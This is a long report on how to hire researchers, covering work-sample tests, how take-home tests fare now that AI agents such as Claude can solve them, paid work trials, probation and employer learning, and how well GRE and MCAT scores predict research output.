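These results support using several short, separate tasks instead of one large one. If an early mistake can ruin an eight-hour project, the employer learns little more from it than from one short task. A group hiring an empirical researcher could ask applicants to find the flaw in an experiment, analyse a small dataset and write a one-page plan, then score each task independently.

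The military examiners agreed so closely because they had detailed scoring guides and steps that came in a fixed order. Research tasks are more like essays, on which graders disagree more. A group can still decide in advance what earns each mark and have two people grade the first ten answers to see where they differ. Giving partial credit for each step also helps. Some of the council's committee members had expected 10 to 15 tasks to be far too few, but according to the chapter, marking each step made each task more informative.

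Graders should not know whose work they are marking or how the applicant did in the interview. Otherwise the test score partly reflects what the group already believed about the applicant. If the group later wants to check its test against job performance, it should hide the scores from the supervisors who rate the new staff. Otherwise it may get an inflated figure like the .69 above.

A test also has to spread out applicants' scores. Suppose a test with finely graded scores has a validity of .30. If the employer makes it so easy that 90% of applicants get full marks and the rest all get the same lower mark, its validity drops to about .18, and the employer can't use it to distinguish among the 90%. A trial run with a few people outside the organisation will usually reveal a test that is too easy, too hard or confusing. AI tools have made easy tests a bigger problem, as Anthropic found with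 its take-home test.

### Short tests for many or long tests for few

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much a longer test improves reliability. If a test has reliability s, and the employer makes it k times as long by adding parts of the same kind and quality, then

new reliability = ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of .50 raises its reliability to (2 × .50) / (1 + .50), or .67. Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so it increases by a factor of √(.67/.50), or about 1.15, and a validity of .30 becomes .35. Doubling the length again raises validity only to .38, and further lengthening can't raise it past .42. A longer test has less random error, but it still doesn't measure persistence or anything else that its tasks leave out.

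Longer tests take more of applicants' and graders' time. Suppose 100 people apply for one post, a two-hour test has a reliability of .50 and a validity of .30, and grading takes half an hour for every two hours of work. The table compares four ways to use the test. The eight-hour version consists of four separate two-hour parts. The last column is the expected performance of the person hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

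| Design | Applicants' hours | Graders' hours | Expected performance of the hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours for all 100 | 200 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Eight hours for 25 chosen at random | 200 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Two hours for all 100, then six more for the top 10 | 260 | 65 | 0.93 |
| Eight hours for all 100 | 800 | 200 | 0.95 |

Giving all 100 applicants the short test works as well as giving a random 25 of them the long test, and takes the same total time. The long test predicts performance better, but there are fewer people to choose from. If a quick screen of CVs predicts performance at all, using it to choose the 25 makes the long test the better option.

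Testing in two stages is much better than either. It gets nearly all the benefit of giving everyone the long test in about a third of the time, because the group spends the extra hours only on people with a realistic chance of being hired. It is also easier on applicants. QIC-WD reports that people like work samples more than other hiring methods, but an unpaid eight-hour test at the start may put off those with full-time jobs or children.

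The figures depend on the group being able to write four separate tasks of equal quality, which is harder for research than for engine-room work. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had trouble designing tests for its own roles. The figures also depend on the group adding the first score to the later ones. If it ignores the first score once the top 10 advance, it loses a quarter of its information about them.

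## Do take-home tests still work when applicants can use AI?

A *take-home test* is a work-sample test that applicants do unsupervised on their own computers. Applicants get hours to work instead of the minutes they would get in an interview, and the test requires little work from the employer until grading starts. But the employer sees only the finished file, and AI models can now produce many of the files that these tests ask for.

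The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Since early 2024 it has used a take-home test to hire performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster on specialised chips. Anthropic had to redesign the test with each new Claude model, as the test's designer, Tristan Hume, explained in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026.

### How Claude overtook the applicants

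Hume wrote a simulator for an imaginary chip and gave applicants four hours to rewrite a slow program so that it ran on the chip in as few clock cycles as possible. Hume wanted the problem to resemble the job, need no specialist knowledge and be fun. It also had to give applicants many separate chances to show skill, and be deep enough that even the strongest would not finish. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but it allowed AI on this one because Hume expected a long problem to be too hard for a model to solve completely.

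More than 1,000 people took the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. The top scorer in the first batch soon found a way around a software bug that was delaying a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little on their CVs. These are good signs, but Hume does not report a correlation between scores and later performance.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole test to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the test there, and cut the time to two hours.

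The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped at what seemed to be a hard limit on memory speed, as most humans do. When Hume told it that a lower count was possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

The test still worked after the first defeat because an agent that anyone can use raises only the scores below its own. Suppose applicants submit the agent's answer whenever it beats theirs, and the test has a validity of .30 without AI. If the agent is as good as the median applicant, everyone in the bottom half gets the same score, and validity falls only to about .26. If it beats 90% of applicants, validity falls to about .16. In both cases the best applicant still comes first, so a group hiring one person in 100 would choose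 the same person as without AI. Once the agent matches the best applicant, everyone can get the same score, and the test can no longer distinguish between applicants.

### A test built on unfamiliar puzzles

Hume first tried a harder problem from real work, which involved rearranging data on a chip without causing memory conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 found an approach Hume had not thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule that approach out, but the model still solved it when given longer to think. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with this problem, so the model's training data probably included plenty of relevant material.

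For the next attempt, Hume wrote a set of unfamiliar puzzles inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players have only a tiny and awkward set of instructions. Applicants have to solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible. The test provides no tools for finding errors, so they must also decide how much time to spend building their own. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people could still beat the model.

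The new test resembles the job less, which Hume regrets, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." A puzzle in an invented language is closer to an ability test than to a work sample, and its value depends on whether people who reason well about unfamiliar machines also make good engineers. Hume says early scores match the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of Anthropic's most capable engineers outscored every candidate. Neither observation shows how well the scores will predict new hires' performance.

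The original test also simplified the real work, so the loss of realism is a matter of degree. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post published about two weeks after Anthropic released the original test to the public, lists standard difficulties that the simulated chip leaves out, such as instructions that take several cycles. It still calls the test an "OK proxy" for the work of compiler engineers, who write the software that translates programs for a chip.

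### Do humans still win with unlimited time?

Anthropic released the original test because people with unlimited time could still beat Claude. Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. The table shows how the models have done since, using figures from Hume and from *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* by Paradigm, an investment firm that runs a public leaderboard for the test. Lower figures are better.

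| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ordinary session, about level with the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | two hours, with software that keeps it working | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours, with improved software | 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one three-hour run | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | one four-hour run | 999 |

Fable 5 needed 27% fewer cycles than the best result Hume reported for Claude, and it took four hours with no human help. It is unclear whether it beat the best human, because the test's documentation on Mintlify says only that the human record is substantially better than 1,363 cycles. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* said that a solution below 1,000 cycles was possible. If the human record is close to 1,000, the human lead that Hume described is gone or nearly gone. Fable 5's training may have helped, because people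 have discussed solutions publicly since January 2026.

The leaderboard can't settle the question either. Paradigm counts 667 players and 14,165 runs, but a player can submit work that an agent did.

### Agents on tasks the length of a test

AI agents now often complete real research tasks of the same length as a two-to-four-hour take-home test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain some of the rise.

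An agent would probably do better on a take-home test than on these tasks, because a fair test has complete instructions and a clear standard for success. Anthropic's test also included a program that computed the score, which an agent can run after every change.

Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. Inference code is close to what performance engineers write. The companies and models differ, but the contrast suggests that an agent can match the best applicants on a test while still failing at much of the job, so an employer can still need good engineers after its test has stopped identifying them.

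### Cover letters after ChatGPT

AI has also weakened written applications, which many employers use to decide who gets a test. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people send a short proposal with each bid for a small project. The data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

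They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, on criteria such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task. Proposals that nearly copied the same worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort as the time between a worker opening the post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took less effort were better tailored.

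Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The effect was large because work history, ratings and other characteristics visible on the site accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

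The 19% comes from simulating a complete loss of information, and Galdin and Silbert inferred ability in the model from bids and effort. Research groups also usually know more about applicants than a client on Freelancer.com does, because they can read papers and code. But the same mechanism applies to them. A careful letter used to show that the applicant cared enough to spend an evening on it, but now the applicant may have just pasted the advertisement into a chatbot.

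The average number of applications per post on Freelancer.com also rose from 29 to 63. An employer in that position has about twice as many applicants to sort and less information about each.

### Interviews by AI and questionnaires answered by AI

Employers also use AI in hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel ran a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more applicants starting work, and 17% more still in the job after 30 days.

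The last two figures are almost equal, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those hired after a human one. The AI interviews let the firm hire more people without a visible drop in quality, but the people hired weren't clearly better. Staying for a month in a call centre is also very different from doing good research. For a research group, the main attraction of an AI interviewer is that it can ask every applicant the same questions, which is half of what makes an interview structured. But it doesn't stop a remote applicant from reading out answers that another AI has written.

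Personality questionnaires are even easier to fake, because the applicant only has to tick boxes. Phillips and Robie, in *Can a computer outfake a human?* (2024), gave four chatbots a job description and asked them to answer as the ideal applicant. GPT-4 did better than students given the same instruction, even on a forced-choice questionnaire. Psychologists designed this format to resist faking by making people choose between equally flattering statements.

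### Banning AI

A ban on AI is meant to measure what applicants can do alone, which is useful if the employer believes unaided skill lets people notice when an AI is wrong. But on an unsupervised test, a ban can fail even if most people obey it. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants secretly use an agent that outscores every human, and those 10 are of average ability. The top scorer will be one of those 10, whose expected job performance is only average. If nobody had cheated and the test had a validity of .30, the top scorer would have been expected to perform 0.75 standard deviations better.

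Banning AI may also drive away applicants who rely on it in their work. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had this problem when comparing developers' speed with and without AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. One participant told METR (2026) that they avoided offering tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand. A two-hour test is a much smaller imposition than a study of someone's regular work, so the effect on applicants is probably weaker.

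### Detecting AI use

Employers can try to enforce a ban by looking for signs of AI in the answers, and the MATS fellowship has flagged applicants for misuse. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. If 10 of 100 applicants use AI, it catches nine and misses one, who stays at the top of the list. It also wrongly flags four or five honest applicants, about a third of everyone flagged.

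AI use is hardest to detect when the answer is a short program or a number, because such answers look much the same whoever produced them. A conversation about the work is a better check. An applicant who wrote the solution should be able to explain why they rejected an alternative, or change the solution when the interviewer alters the problem. This catches people who don't understand what they submitted, though someone who studied the AI's answer carefully may still pass.

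### Allowing AI and scoring the joint result

Hume rejected a ban on AI partly because it would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job and should be able to distinguish themselves with it. If everyone may use AI, applicants who follow the rules aren't at a disadvantage, and the test is more like current work. One leaderboard host, quoted by Baidya, called the problem Anthropic released "a really great test for AI tool proficiency".

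An applicant who uses AI may contribute very little to the work. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, Yi typed about five short sentences, mostly to keep OpenAI's Codex agent running, and the agent reached 1,347 cycles, better than any score Hume reported for Claude.

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested passing only applicants who did much better than Claude Code alone. Hume thought this would fail too, because people spend about half of a two-hour test understanding the problem. Claude would be far ahead by then, and an applicant's best strategy might be to let it do the work.

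When applicants use AI, their scores also depend on which model they can afford. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. Of two equally skilled applicants, the one with the newer model would look much better. An employer that allows AI should give everyone the same model and spending limit.

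A more promising approach is to grade the parts of the work that agents do badly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' research judgment. A research group could plant several errors in an agent's analysis, then score applicants on how many they find and which follow-up experiment they would run. The group would need to check the test regularly against new models, because an agent may soon find the errors too. Hume says that Anthropic's engineers now spend much of their time debugging, designing systems and verifying that systems are correct, and that these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

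### Supervised tests and longer trials

If applicants take the test in a supervised room on the employer's computer, the employer controls which tools they use. This is the most reliable way to measure unaided skill. It also allows a fair test of working with AI, since everyone has the same model. The employer pays for rooms, staff and perhaps travel, so it can test only a few finalists.

Supervision also removes much of the appeal of take-home tests. Hume chose the format because applicants could work in their own editor with nobody watching, and because a normal 50-minute interview leaves too little time to understand an unfamiliar system or build tools for it. A full day in an office would solve the time problem, but applicants would still feel the pressure of being watched.

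For most research groups, the best compromise is probably a take-home test that allows AI, followed by a supervised session in which finalists defend and extend their answers. The evidence for this is indirect, because the .33 validity for work samples comes from studies published by 2005, long before applicants could delegate the task to an AI agent.

Longer trials measure more of the job, including whether someone chooses sensible problems and checks an agent's output before relying on it. Length alone does less than it used to to stop candidates from handing the work to an agent, because agents have improved quickly on tasks of four to eight hours. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of that length at OpenAI had needed at least one human intervention. An employer that watches a candidate work for several days can see when the candidate intervenes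 and whether they were right to.

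## What does a paid trial period reveal that a test does not?

A *work trial* is a paid period of real or simulated work before the employer finally decides whether to hire someone. It can show how the person copes with vague instructions and criticism, and a long trial comes closer than a short test to measuring typical performance.

Employers use the term "trial" loosely. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used a 120-minute "work trial" for operations jobs in 2026, which was effectively a work-sample test. The best-documented long trial lasted three months.

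### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety among other causes, advertised for research analysts. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes the process and what went wrong with it. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests and an interview, usually also remote. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month trial at its office, and 12 took part, starting in September.

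Nearly all the trialists worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. Each also did at least one project suited to their likely specialism. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12 trialists. It also hired one applicant without a trial because they had done so well on the work tests.

The hirers used work tests from GiveWell and a new one they wrote to simulate evaluating a grant. GiveWell had refined its tests over several years and knew what a good answer looked like. The hirers found these tests fairer and more reliable than the new one, but less like the job. They learned something about fit from the new test, but thought people who already knew certain ideas might have scored too well on it.

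That flaw may have affected who reached the trial. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks. People in those networks were probably more likely to have seen the ideas before. Open Philanthropy graded the tests without names, but that cannot remove the advantage of already knowing the material.

Even after all this testing, the hirers felt they could not judge most candidates well until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could do so much sooner than four to six weeks, even with improvements. Part of the reason was that the organisation was still working out what the job was. Much of the work was new to it, so it could not show trialists a finished example or tell them clearly how it would judge their projects. A group hiring for well-defined work, such as running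 a standard set of experiments, might need less time.

Trialists also found the programme more stressful than Open Philanthropy had expected. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organisation would not run such a large programme in 2019 and would probably try out far fewer people, designing a trial for each one.

Muehlhauser wrote too soon after the hiring to report how well the new analysts did the job. The two months therefore measure how long the hirers took to become confident in their judgments, which may still have been wrong. The round also can't show whether the trial picked better analysts than the test scores alone would have.

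### Shorter trials since then

Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) describes a process built around work tests and mentions no long trial. The first step after the résumé screen is usually a paid test, which staff grade without knowing who took it. A test may take five hours, and grading a full round may take a week. Because language models have made writing skill harder to assess, the organisation is designing tests of judgment in complex situations and trying formats that include video.

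Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, acknowledged that early versions of its tests had sometimes caused applicants unnecessary work or stress. It began paying people to try out new tests before any applicant saw them.

METR seems to have moved the same way. METR (2026) still lists a general-interest form from January 2023 that describes one to three work tests and, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks. METR's *Careers* page describes some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. According to the job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR judges candidates "primarily through work tests" and is flexible about the trial.

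Charities outside AI safety use short trials too. Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective* describes a search for a research communicator that began with about 145 applicants. The charity used short written answers to narrow the pool to 24, a two-hour test to narrow it to five, and an 11-hour trial to narrow it to two, then hired one of them. The five trials took 55 hours of applicants' time, about as much as the 24 tests.

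A two-day trial cannot replace a three-month one. It resembles a long supervised work-sample test, but staff also get to meet the candidate and ask about each decision. Fellowships are closer to the old three-month trial because they let employers see months of someone's research before offering a job.

### How certainty grows with weeks observed

A simple model shows why trials lasting days and trials lasting months differ so much. Suppose performance has a standard deviation of 1 among applicants, and a group's tests and interviews have a combined validity of .50. A candidate scores two standard deviations above average, so the group expects her performance to be 1.0 above the applicant average. The error in that forecast has a standard deviation of √(1 − .50²), or .87.

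In each week of a trial, the group sees her true performance plus some random error. Bayes' rule combines the forecast with what the group has seen:

new estimate = (h × forecast + n × average of weekly work) / (h + n)

After n weeks, the variance of the remaining error is h/(h + n) times its starting value, where h is the variance of one week's error divided by the variance of the forecast's error. The variance of the remaining error therefore falls to half its starting value after h weeks.

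If one week's error has a standard deviation of 2, two days of ordinary work are about as informative as a work-sample test with a validity of .30. That seems plausible because ordinary work isn't arranged to bring out differences between people. With that error, h is 4/.75, or 5.3 weeks.

Suppose the candidate's work is only as good as the average applicant's, which is 0 on this scale. After two days, the group's estimate of her falls only from 1.0 to .93. After four weeks it is .57, and after eight weeks it is .40. If the group wants to hire anyone it estimates to be above .50, it should still hire her after four weeks of average work but not after eight.

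A trial is less useful when test scores already leave little doubt about a candidate. Before any trial, this candidate has a 28% chance of being below the .50 bar, compared with 12% for someone who scored three standard deviations above average. That lower risk is a reasonable argument for hiring an outstanding test-taker without a trial, as Open Philanthropy did.

In the model so far, each week's error is independent of the last, which is too optimistic. If the manager happens to like the candidate, or the main project happens to suit her, the same error recurs every week and a longer trial does not remove it. The last column of the table adds a persistent error with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Both columns give the validity of the tests and the trial combined.

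| Length of trial | Errors independent each week | Some error persists |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | .50 | .50 |
| Two days | .55 | .55 |
| Four weeks | .76 | .71 |
| Eight weeks | .84 | .76 |
| 13 weeks | .88 | .78 |
| 26 weeks | .93 | .81 |

The persistent error limits validity to .84 however long the trial lasts, and most of the gain comes in the first two months. An employer can reduce this error by giving the candidate several different projects and having more than one person judge the work, which improves validity more than a fourth month with the same manager.

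Both columns also treat performance as fixed, but new researchers improve. If a candidate's work gets steadily better, her average over the trial underestimates her current ability, and the later weeks should count for more. A one-day test cannot measure that improvement.

### What economists know about employer learning

Economists have used wages to estimate how fast employers learn about workers. The method needs a measure of ability that researchers have but employers don't. American surveys provide one, because many of their young participants took the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the US military uses to screen recruits.

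If employers learn about workers' ability on the job, wages should increasingly follow the test score that employers can't see, rather than reflect schooling and other visible facts throughout a career. Farber and Gibbons found in 1996 that the test score became more closely related to wages as workers gained experience. Altonji and Pierret found in 2001 that the weight on schooling also fell, as expected if employers had used education to guess at ability and later needed to guess less.

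*The Speed of Employer Learning* (Lange, 2007) used this pattern to estimate how quickly employers learn, and found that their initial errors about a worker fall by half within three years. The model is the same kind as the one above, with normally distributed beliefs that employers update as experience accumulates, so the results can be compared directly. A three-month trial removes only about 8% of the initial error if h is three years, but 71% if h is 5.3 weeks and errors are independent.

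The gap is so large mainly because Lange's estimate is based on wages, which adjust slowly and depend partly on what other employers know. Those employers know less than a manager who works beside someone every day. The estimate still casts doubt on the idea that a few weeks are enough to know someone. If general ability, which the AFQT measures, takes years to show up fully in pay, some of what matters about a researcher may take longer than a trial to show up in their work.

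### The old validity figure for job tryouts

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 table included a "job tryout", in which an employer hires people after minimal screening, watches them for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. The table listed its validity as .44, lower than the .51 for a structured interview. Adding a tryout to an ability test raised validity from .51 to .58.

This is surprisingly low. Under the assumptions in the table above, a six-month trial without any earlier tests should have a validity of .78, even with the persistent error. Either the model overestimates the validity of trials or the employers in those studies made poor use of what they saw.

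It is hard to tell which, because the evidence behind the .44 is thin. It comes from Hunter and Hunter's 1984 meta-analysis, the same poorly documented source as the old work-sample estimate, and Sackett and colleagues did not re-estimate it in 2022. Schmidt and Hunter also had no direct data on how tryout ratings correlate with ability, so they used the correlation for work samples to get the .58. The .44 is weak evidence about a modern research trial, where the candidates have already passed several tests and the work is very different.

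### Probation and the reluctance to dismiss

Schmidt and Hunter suspected that tryouts fail partly because supervisors dislike dismissing people and gradually lower their standards to avoid it. The US civil service offers a large test of this. Since 1883, the law has required new federal employees to serve a probationary period, normally one year. During it, an agency can dismiss someone for poor work with little more than a written notice. After that, the employee is entitled to advance notice and can reply and appeal.

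The Merit Systems Protection Board's *The Probationary Period* (2005) describes a survey of about 1,000 new employees and their supervisors, of whom 60% responded. Among supervisors who said they would not choose the same person again, 52% expected to keep that person past probation, and only 31% expected not to. These percentages come from a small group, since just 11% of supervisors said they would not choose the same person again or were unsure. But official records also show that agencies rarely dismiss probationers. They removed 1.6% of employees in the first year of service, although 43% of supervisors had seen poor performance from at least one probationer in the previous three years.

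Over 95% of supervisors knew the appointment was not yet final, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain why weak employees were kept on. Some feared that if they dismissed a weak employee, they would lose the post and have nobody to do the work. Others said their agency required so much paperwork that it was hardly easier than dismissing permanent staff.

The default also mattered, because probationers became permanent unless someone acted. Only 5% of supervisors preferred this arrangement, while nearly 70% thought they should have to certify that the person had succeeded. The Merit Systems Protection Board recommended requiring certification, and the government adopted the idea 20 years later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Probationary Periods to Improve the Federal Service* (2025) announced an order under which employees no longer gain tenure unless their agency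 certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. A later rule from the Office of Personnel Management gives dismissed probationers only a limited appeal.

The new default should make it easier to dismiss weak employees, but it also makes it easier to dismiss good ones for reasons unrelated to their work. Appeal rights exist partly to prevent dismissals of the second kind.

Open Philanthropy's trial already worked this way, since it ended unless the organisation made an offer. Open Philanthropy hired a third of its trialists, whereas federal agencies keep nearly everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because a federal manager has already picked one person for one post, while Open Philanthropy deliberately brought in more people than it expected to hire. Trying out several people at once helps, because it is easier to turn someone down when another good candidate is also on trial.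 An employer that tries out one person at a time can get some of the same protection by writing down the standard for an offer before the trial starts and having someone other than the manager apply it. The power to dismiss also makes riskier candidates worth considering, but only if the employer is willing to use it.

### What trials cost, and who can't take them

Open Philanthropy paid its trialists a salary, provided health insurance, and helped with housing and moving. It also promised three months of severance pay to anyone who did not get an offer. If none of the eight people it did not hire received an offer, each cost six months' pay, including severance. That comes to a year's salary for each of the four people who joined after the trial, although the organisation also got some useful work from the trialists.

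Tr periods can take up a lot of managers' time. If supervising and assessing each trialist takes four hours a week, a 13-week trial of 12 people takes 624 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work for one person. In a small research group, those hours come from the senior researchers with the least time to spare.

For applicants, the main drawback of a trial period is usually that they would have to leave their current job. Severance pay helps if they aren't kept on, but it doesn't get them their old job back. The risk is hardest on people with children or no savings. It is also bad for the employer, because people who already have a good research job are among the strongest candidates and have the most to lose by leaving for a trial.

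Open Philanthropy's low withdrawal rate may understate how many good people a trial puts off. Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that the demanding process might have put off fewer good people than feared. But most applicants never got close to the trial, and people who could not consider three months away may not have applied. Of the 17 people invited to the trial, five did not take part, though one of them may have been the applicant who was hired directly.

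Visa rules also exclude some candidates from paid trials. Applicants can take a remote test from anywhere, but a paid trial in an American office may require permission to work. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants said they would need a visa to work in the United States, as did 30% (about 17) of the 58 who did best on its tests. METR pays for its trials only where visa and other rules allow. In another job advertisement, *Head of People*, METR offers help with visas but warns that sponsorship does not succeed for every role and candidate.

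Being watched also changes how people work. Almost anyone can be punctual, patient and keen for two days, so a short trial measures something close to maximum performance. That behaviour is harder to keep up in a longer trial, but the pressure can also make good people look worse than they are. Candidates who don't know how the employer will judge them may choose a cautious project, which reveals little about their research judgment. Telling candidates the criteria on the first day and giving feedback every week makes the trial fairer and more like the job.

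A part-time remote trial of 10 or 20 hours avoids some of these problems, since people can do it in the evenings without leaving their jobs. It can't show whether someone persists for months, but a former manager may have watched the candidate for years. According to *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, on recruitment at the Effective Altruism Foundation, reference checks "can mimic a longer trial" by showing how someone behaves in ordinary work. References had a validity of only .26 in the old figures, and referees have reasons to be kind, so an employer will learn more by asking about specific incidents than by asking for a general opinion.

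## Do these methods work for choosing researchers?

Most of the validities in the standard tables come from studies of ordinary jobs, with supervisors' ratings as the measure of performance. Research results can take years to appear, and a supervisor's opinion may be a poor guide to them. The closest evidence on hiring researchers comes from doctoral programmes and grant competitions, where several studies have compared what selectors knew about applicants with the applicants' later research.

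### Admissions to MD-PhD programmes

American MD-PhD programmes train doctors to become researchers. About 1,800 people apply each year and 700 enrol. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* whether the facts in an application predict who stays in research. Their main sample was 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes who had finished all their training by 2015. They fitted a statistical model to 70% of the graduates and tested it on the other 30%. The model used college grades, scores on the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), years between college and medical school, and a few personal characteristics.

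The model failed to predict who would finish within eight years, who would end up in a workplace suited to research, or who would spend at least half their time on research. A second sample of 593 students at two medical schools included the admissions committee's overall score for each student, which drew on interviews. Adding that score did not help predict which students would drop out, as 70 did, or how many papers students would publish.

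These results are less damning than they look, because Brass and colleagues treat an AUC of .70 as the lowest acceptable value. About 80% of the graduates worked in places suited to research. With that split, a predictor reaches .70 only if its correlation with people's inclination to stay in research is about .40. A predictor with a correlation of .30, roughly as good as a typical work-sample test, would have an AUC of about .65 and fail. The average MCAT scores of those who stayed and those who left differed significantly, but the two groups overlapped so much that the scores were little use for judging an individual.

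The outcomes also measure career choice more than quality, because a brilliant scientist and a mediocre one both count as successes if they work at universities.

Bills, VanHouten and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, counted the papers published by 153 graduates of Vanderbilt University's programme. They split the graduates into three groups by the version of the MCAT they had taken. In the middle group of 65, graduates had a quarter of a paper fewer for each extra point on the test. There was no relationship in the other two groups, and MCAT scores did not predict the type of first job in any group. With so many comparisons, the one negative association could easily be due to chance.

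### Graduate admission tests and research output

Many American doctoral programmes have used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which include general tests of verbal and quantitative reasoning and separate subject tests. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled 1,753 samples with 82,659 students. The table gives its correlations, corrected for range restriction. The correlations with faculty ratings are also corrected for unreliable measurement of those ratings, but the correlations with papers and citations have no such correction.

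| Test | Faculty ratings | Research productivity | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .42 | .09 | .17 |
| Quantitative | .47 | .11 | .23 |
| Subject knowledge | .50 | .21 | .24 |

The tests predict faculty ratings of students much better than they predict how much research the students produce. The extra correction explains only part of this difference. Before any corrections, the quantitative test correlated .25 with faculty ratings and .08 with productivity, which was mostly measured by the number of papers or conference presentations.

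The evidence on output is also old and narrow. The productivity figures are based on about 3,000 people and the citation figures on 2,306. All the citation data and most of the productivity data come from a 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships. The subject tests were the best predictors of every outcome in the table, which is consistent with the good record of job knowledge tests in ordinary hiring.

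Newer studies of single programmes mostly find no link between admissions measures and research productivity. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed 280 students who started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina (UNC) between 2008 and 2010. They compared students who had three or more first-author papers, one or two, papers but none as first author, and no papers. The groups did not differ significantly in GRE scores, college grades, months of earlier research or interview ratings. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, also found that GRE scores at Vanderbilt did not predict first-author papers or fellowships.

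### What a null result in a selective programme can show

*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that such programmes have already screened their students for the reasoning skills the GRE measures. A null result in these programmes therefore does not show how students with low scores would have done.

Among everyone who takes the GRE, percentile scores have a standard deviation of about 29. Among UNC's students, it was 17 on the quantitative test, so u is about .6. With that restriction, Kuncel and colleagues' correlation of .11 would fall to about .07, and a sample of 280 is too small to reliably distinguish .07 from zero. A correlation of .30 would have fallen only to .19, which the study would probably have detected. The UNC result is therefore evidence against a strong relationship but not against a weak one. Even the evidence against a strong relationship assumes that students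 with low scores were not admitted for other strengths, because such admissions would hide more of the relationship.

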